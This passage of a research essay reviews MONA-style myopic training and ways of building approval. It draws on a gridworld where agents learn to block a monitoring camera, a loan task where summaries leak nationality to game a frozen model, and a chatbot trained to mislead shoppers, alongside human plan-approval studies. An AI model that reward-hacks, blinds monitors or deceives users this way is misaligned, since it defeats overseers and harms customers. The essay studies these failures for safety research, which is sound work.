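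The rule is less strict about immediate effects. In the comments on the post, a reader asks how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer. An overseer who never saw what an action did might reward clicks that look sensible but achieve nothing. A reply recommends showing the overseer the immediate consequence of each action, such as the page that loads after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly errors. This recommendation fits the theorem, since a MONA agent already has an incentive to control its immediate state.

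Suppose the agent has to book a table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer can see the menu and approve going back. According to the reply, the agent should therefore be inefficient but not useless. An overseer who has seen the new page no longer judges the click entirely in advance, but the agent gains nothing from what happens after that page appears.

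### Six ways to build approval

Some forms of approval fall between a person's opinion and a recorded outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to generally bring higher measured rewards and less safety.

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so. A loan officer would ask, "Could I make a fair decision from this summary?" The system gains only by helping with a plan the overseer could carry out, or by seeming to. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because it gives no credit for preparing something the overseer couldn't complete.

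2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what the system does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or executed, so this allows more strategies. The system can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is.

3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. The system now gains from anything the predictor expects to work, including things the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer also has to worry about whether the predictor will mention what matters.

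4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and the reward they obtain becomes the approval. The system gains nothing from setting up a cheat that the overseer would almost certainly not complete. But it can gain by nudging the overseer into completing one unawares, as the loan summaries did with the frozen model.

5. The system itself finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is imperfect, the system at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, and note that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

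6. The overseer lets the system finish the task in reality, observes the reward and does the calculation that ordinary training would have done. The incentives are then those of ordinary training, and MONA has no benefit.

The first two methods collect advance endorsement. The last three produce outcome-dependent labels, which depend on what happened after the step, even if only in a simulation. Rollout labels belong with the method in which the overseer finishes the task, except that a language model finishes it instead.

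Farquhar and colleagues expect that having the overseer predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they count their main experiments as examples of this. That description fits the loan rater poorly, because it predicted nothing and only looked for a single fault. The experiments show that a short horizon works with a label that ignores the outcome, but not how well it works with an overseer who seriously tries to predict the outcome.

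Both ends of the list have drawbacks. Heath gives the example of a system that designs and runs scientific experiments. If the overseer rewards statistically significant results, this brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries. If the overseer rewards only adherence to a preregistered plan, the system may be too restricted to discover anything.

### Prediction markets and simulators

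Prediction markets are the hardest case to classify. Both the paper and the introductory post allow an overseer to use them, but Farquhar and colleagues warn in their list of six methods that a market could reward the cheating that MONA should prevent.

They warn that, in the loan task, a trader in the market may notice that a summary carries information about nationality. The trader correctly concludes that the decision will probably earn a high reward, and has no reason to mention that the designers would object. The overseer sees a high price, approves the summary and unknowingly rewards the cheat.

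This is close to a rollout. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the frozen model's decision matches the label. Given the earlier figures, well-informed traders would price the neutral summary at about 60 cents and the other summary at about 75 cents. An overseer who approved summaries according to price would therefore prefer the one that scored higher in the rollouts, even though the approval came before the model's decision.

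Forbidding the overseer from observing what happened isn't enough, because a perfect forecast of a result contains as much information as the result. The same problem arises if the overseer watches an accurate simulation to the end and rates how it turned out. MONA's protection comes from limiting the system to plans whose merits the overseer can follow, and the overseer can't tell from a price of 75 cents why a plan is good.

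An overseer can still use forecasts. A research team could explain why it expects one summary to lead to better decisions than another, and the overseer could then approve or reject the explanation. If the explanation was that the summary gave away the applicant's nationality, the overseer would reject it. This depends on the team being honest and thorough. The same problem arises with the traders, but it is probably more manageable with a team because the overseer can question it. The overseer could also ask the traders to forecast something else, such as whether a panel that investigated the decision would find it fair, though this helps only as far as the panel can detect unfairness.

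In a record of what a judge knew, whether they had seen a forecast of the result matters almost as much as whether they had seen the result itself. A label from someone who approved a plan after reading a market price that forecast its result is weaker evidence about the plan than a label from someone who had to work out the plan's merits.

### The camera gridworld

The language-model tasks have only two steps each, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated grid to study longer cheats. On a four-by-four board, an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in and receive the box reward twice.

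The approval comes from a policy that does the task as intended and pushes in only one box. The researchers calculated how well this policy would do from each position. They could also calculate the agent's best action exactly for any horizon, from one step to the full 50-move episode.

With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With long horizons, it learned to block the camera.

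Approval based on how a fixed policy would finish the task therefore worked in the grid and failed in the loan task, probably because the two policies would finish differently. The grid's policy would never go on to push in a second box, so under that policy blocking the camera only wastes moves. In the loan task, however, anything in the summary could sway the frozen model's decision. This matches the condition in the list of six methods that letting the overseer finish the task is safe only against cheats the overseer would almost certainly not complete.

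The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the errors were larger, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. The agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task when the researchers removed the approval altogether. But it avoided cheating better with no approval than with very noisy approval, whose typical error of 0.9 was almost as large as the reward for a box.

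Random errors in approval and dependence on the outcome are different faults. The errors in the grid were unrelated to the camera, so they were as likely to discourage blocking it as to encourage it. The frozen loan model could estimate the measured reward quite accurately and still favour the cheat every time, because the cheat did raise that reward. Testing whether approval predicts reward would therefore make the loan approval look better than the noisy approval in the grid, even though the loan approval was more dangerous.

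Two variations tested how much the short horizon itself prevented cheating. In one, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, which shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from ever trying the cheat. In the other, they varied the number of boxes the agent needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to cheat. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

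### A learned approver

Outside a small grid, nobody can calculate ideal approval for every position. The learned approver that Heath tested in March 2026 is closer to what developers of real systems would have to use.

Two simple classifiers, trained on individual steps sampled from episodes, determine the approval for each step. One predicts the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. The approval is the first probability minus the second. For example, a step with a 60% chance of intended behaviour and a 30% chance of cheating gets 0.3. In the table, the figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that the DeepMind researchers had released, not from new training runs.

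| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The absence of cheating in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed in roughly 88% of episodes, and as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 steps, and most settings had a single run, so chance may also have affected the figures.

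More training could make the agent competent, or it could reveal cheating that the approver doesn't discourage. A more informative comparison would include an agent given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't cheat either, the absence of cheating couldn't be attributed to the learned approver.

The design also assumes that someone can tell cheating from intended behaviour when preparing the classifiers' training data. On a small grid, a program can do this by checking how many boxes went into the hole. But MONA is attractive mainly because it should prevent cheats that overseers can't recognize, and the second classifier would have no examples of those to learn from.

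Heath proposes next testing approval from rollouts, in which either the overseer's policy or the agent's own policy finishes the task. In the grid, this would show whether safety declines in the order that Farquhar and colleagues expect. So far they have tested rollout approval on a language model only in the loan task, with a frozen model in place of the overseer.

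## People judging a plan before and after its result

Programs and language models supplied the approval in DeepMind's and Heath's experiments. When people supply it, knowing how a method turned out may change their opinion of it. Psychologists have tested this and found a large difference, so labels that people give afterwards may not be able to stand in for advance endorsement.

### One decision with two endings

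In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American students to rate the decisions in 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

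The students rated the quality of thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning the opposite decision would have been equally good. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the outcome was irrelevant to the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey call the outcome's effect on the ratings "outcome bias."

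People don't reliably notice when outcomes influence their judgment. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by averages of 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably hid some of the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the bypass case. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died.

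Many of these participants may not have seen this as a mistake. When the researchers asked whether participants should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". But the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Telling labellers to ignore the result might help a little but probably wouldn't be enough.

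Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk seem more important. In a further experiment, they asked students how important the arguments for and against each decision were. Students gave more weight to the arguments in favour after good results, but only when a physician had made the decision about surgery, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

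Another experiment used gambles so that participants wouldn't suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants rated his choice from −30 to 30. Taking the gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Taking the $200 averaged 15.1 if participants learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won, although he received $200 in both cases. A fact that the chooser didn't have can therefore affect how people judge the choice, even if it had no effect on what happened. The answer key that OpenAI gave its PRM800K labellers is a fact of this kind.

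Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation, which resembles OpenAI's question of whether a smart person might try a step. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The result still influenced answers about other people's choices, though less than it influenced the ratings of quality.

Neither study of the bypass case included people who were never told the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. Without that comparison, nobody could use these figures to work out how a person who labelled a plan after learning its outcome would have labelled it before.

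Baron and Hershey accept, though, that an outcome is useful evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't. A coding agent that has read a whole codebase often has more information than its reviewer, so if a strange plan works, there may have been a good reason for it. But the agent may also have found a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

### The case for hindsight

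In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who give feedback before they know the result are too easy to mislead. They must predict the results of an AI system's advice, and the advice itself shapes their prediction. Training on their feedback can therefore teach a system to make people optimistic instead of advising them well.

In simplified form, the paper compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

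$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[U(s,z)].$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ is how well things will go for that user if the world is in state $s$. Both formulas average $U$ over possible states of the world. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs $b$, which the system can influence. The hindsight value uses the beliefs $P$ of a separate world model, whose information $w$ can exclude the conversation. If a chatbot convinces a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, this raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

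Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask for them. A large Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. For ordinary training, it compared them right after deciding, but for hindsight training it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers then trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons.

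They measured the true value of each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Ordinary training steadily raised the simulated customers' satisfaction, while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television and none of the three options was 8K. The chatbot with ordinary training claimed two of them were, while the one with hindsight training said none were.

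Two hundred people then tried the chatbots, half using each kind. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
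| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A language model gave all the training feedback, so the study doesn't directly show what training on people's ratings would do. But people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, so training on those ratings would have done little to favour the honest one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had reported that training for human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In the shopping experiment, the advice actually got worse as satisfaction rose.

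The customers mainly lacked information. A checker with the product table could have marked "this television has 8K resolution" as false before anyone bought the television. Checking would help less with another behavior that Liang and colleagues describe, leaving out a product's faults or playing them down.

### Hindsight and multi-step cheating

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues reply that MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as misleading a customer, and that hindsight feedback addresses this problem. Showing the rater what happened next can expose the deception, but it can also bring back multi-step reward hacking, as in the loan experiment. They would rather have raters judge plans before seeing the results and deal with misleading answers by other means, such as better tools for supervisors.

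A shopping chatbot could exploit hindsight in a similar way. Suppose it persuades customers that they don't need 8K resolution, then sells them an ordinary television. They would still be satisfied in hindsight because the television would meet their changed needs. This was unlikely in Liang and colleagues' experiment because each customer had a fixed requirement.

The disagreement depends largely on how well the revealed result measures what people want. In the shop, the main thing that mattered was whether the product met the requirement, whereas the reward in the loan task was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Liang and colleagues simulate results instead of waiting for real ones, but if a simulation leaves out something important, its result is also a poor measure of what people want.

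### Trusting a flawed plan

Alternatively, people can judge plans in advance, but they must then be able to tell good plans from bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this ability in 248 people, using an assistant based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and all participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

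On average, about 87% of people who could not edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or correct. Depending on the task and group, the share ranged from 79% to 97% for flawed plans and from 81% to 97% for correct ones.

Some of the flaws were hard to see. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so the assistant left one out. He and colleagues counted the plan for the credit card bill as flawed, but trusting it was more reasonable than their scoring suggests, because the assistant still completed the task for at least 72% of those who could not edit the plan. By contrast, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but when the assistant planned and acted without human involvement, it succeeded only 6% of the time, mostly because it chose an unsuitable itinerary.

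Letting people edit the plans helped with the currency task, which nobody completed without editing and 10% to 13% completed with it. But people also edited the three plans that were already correct, and on average made each one worse. Across the six tasks, average plan quality fell from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

### Plan approval in current tools

Many coding tools now have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built one for spreadsheets at Microsoft and tested it with 24 people. Only 10 of them made any change to the first plan, and only 2 edited the plan directly, though 14 said they liked being able to. The finished workbooks differed little from those the same people made without a plan.

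Before writing a plan, the agent asked participants what they wanted, and they answered 88 of its 99 questions. Participants expressed 37% of their new requirements in those answers and only 7% in response to seeing the plan. The tasks, such as making a household budget, had many acceptable solutions, so the study can't show whether people would have caught a bad plan. But it suggests that someone who approves a plan may have preferences they would express only if asked a specific question.

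Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, since the user may just want something added, but the high rate suggests that many people read the plans.

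Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier, and gave no false-alarm rate for that test. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

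Programmers' reports of their own habits also suggest that they check actions less carefully than code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. People who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than people who didn't, so knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make someone careful.

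Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop raise the same difficulty. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, an agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts and asks them to approve consequential actions. Someone buying museum tickets could tell it to use the museum's own website, then approve the payment. But users have to understand a plan before they can correct it, and participants in a small study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering such agents, struggled to form an accurate picture of the proposed plans. The 12 users of AI tools in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could also describe times when they had checked less, but they might not have noticed it as it happened.

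### Plan approvals as training data

Users of these tools approve a plan before the agent acts, so their approval is close to the label that most of the safety arguments require. Few such approvals seem to have become training data. The closest case is in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which trains a small reward model on 1,130 human preferences between plans for recovering from harm. Each example contains a scenario, the state of the computer and two plans, one of which the annotator preferred, but no result. A preference is weaker than an endorsement because the annotator might have refused both plans if given the choice.

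The public benchmark released with *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) consists of pairs of recorded runs, so anyone judging them can see what the agent went on to do. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes how some programmers keep agents' plans in public repositories beside the code, but a saved plan doesn't show that anyone approved it beforehand. The usage records behind Anthropic's 39% would be much more useful, but its announcement gives only the rate.

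### What a fallible approval is worth

An approval is informative only if people approve bad plans less often than good ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{odds of bad, given approval} = \text{odds of bad} \times \frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{good})}.$$

For the plans that participants in He and colleagues' study could not edit, the fraction is about 0.87/0.87, or 1, so a participant's trust in one of those plans is no evidence that it was good.

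In Anthropic's figures, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all permission requests, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. These figures suggest that approval multiplies the odds of danger by roughly 0.89. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, approval lowers the risk only to about 0.9 in 100. Refusals are more informative, because a refusal multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Datasets built from such records should therefore keep the refusals and, if possible, the reasons for them.

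Under myopic training, an agent rewarded by a reviewer who hasn't seen the results has no reason to set up a later cheat, even if the reviewer is careless. But a careless reviewer teaches the agent little about which plans are good, and rewards a plan that only looks sensible as much as a sound one.

Correctness checks help most when people approve a plan because they believe something false or miss a detail. A program could have counted the transactions in each step of the currency plan, or compared the chatbot's claim about 8K resolution with the product table. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes such automatic checks to supplement human review for properties that require no judgement. They can run before the agent acts and don't depend on how the plan turns out, so they avoid the main drawback of hindsight. Reviewers could then focus more on questions a program can't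 settle, such as whether five more years of life are worth an 8% risk of dying in surgery.
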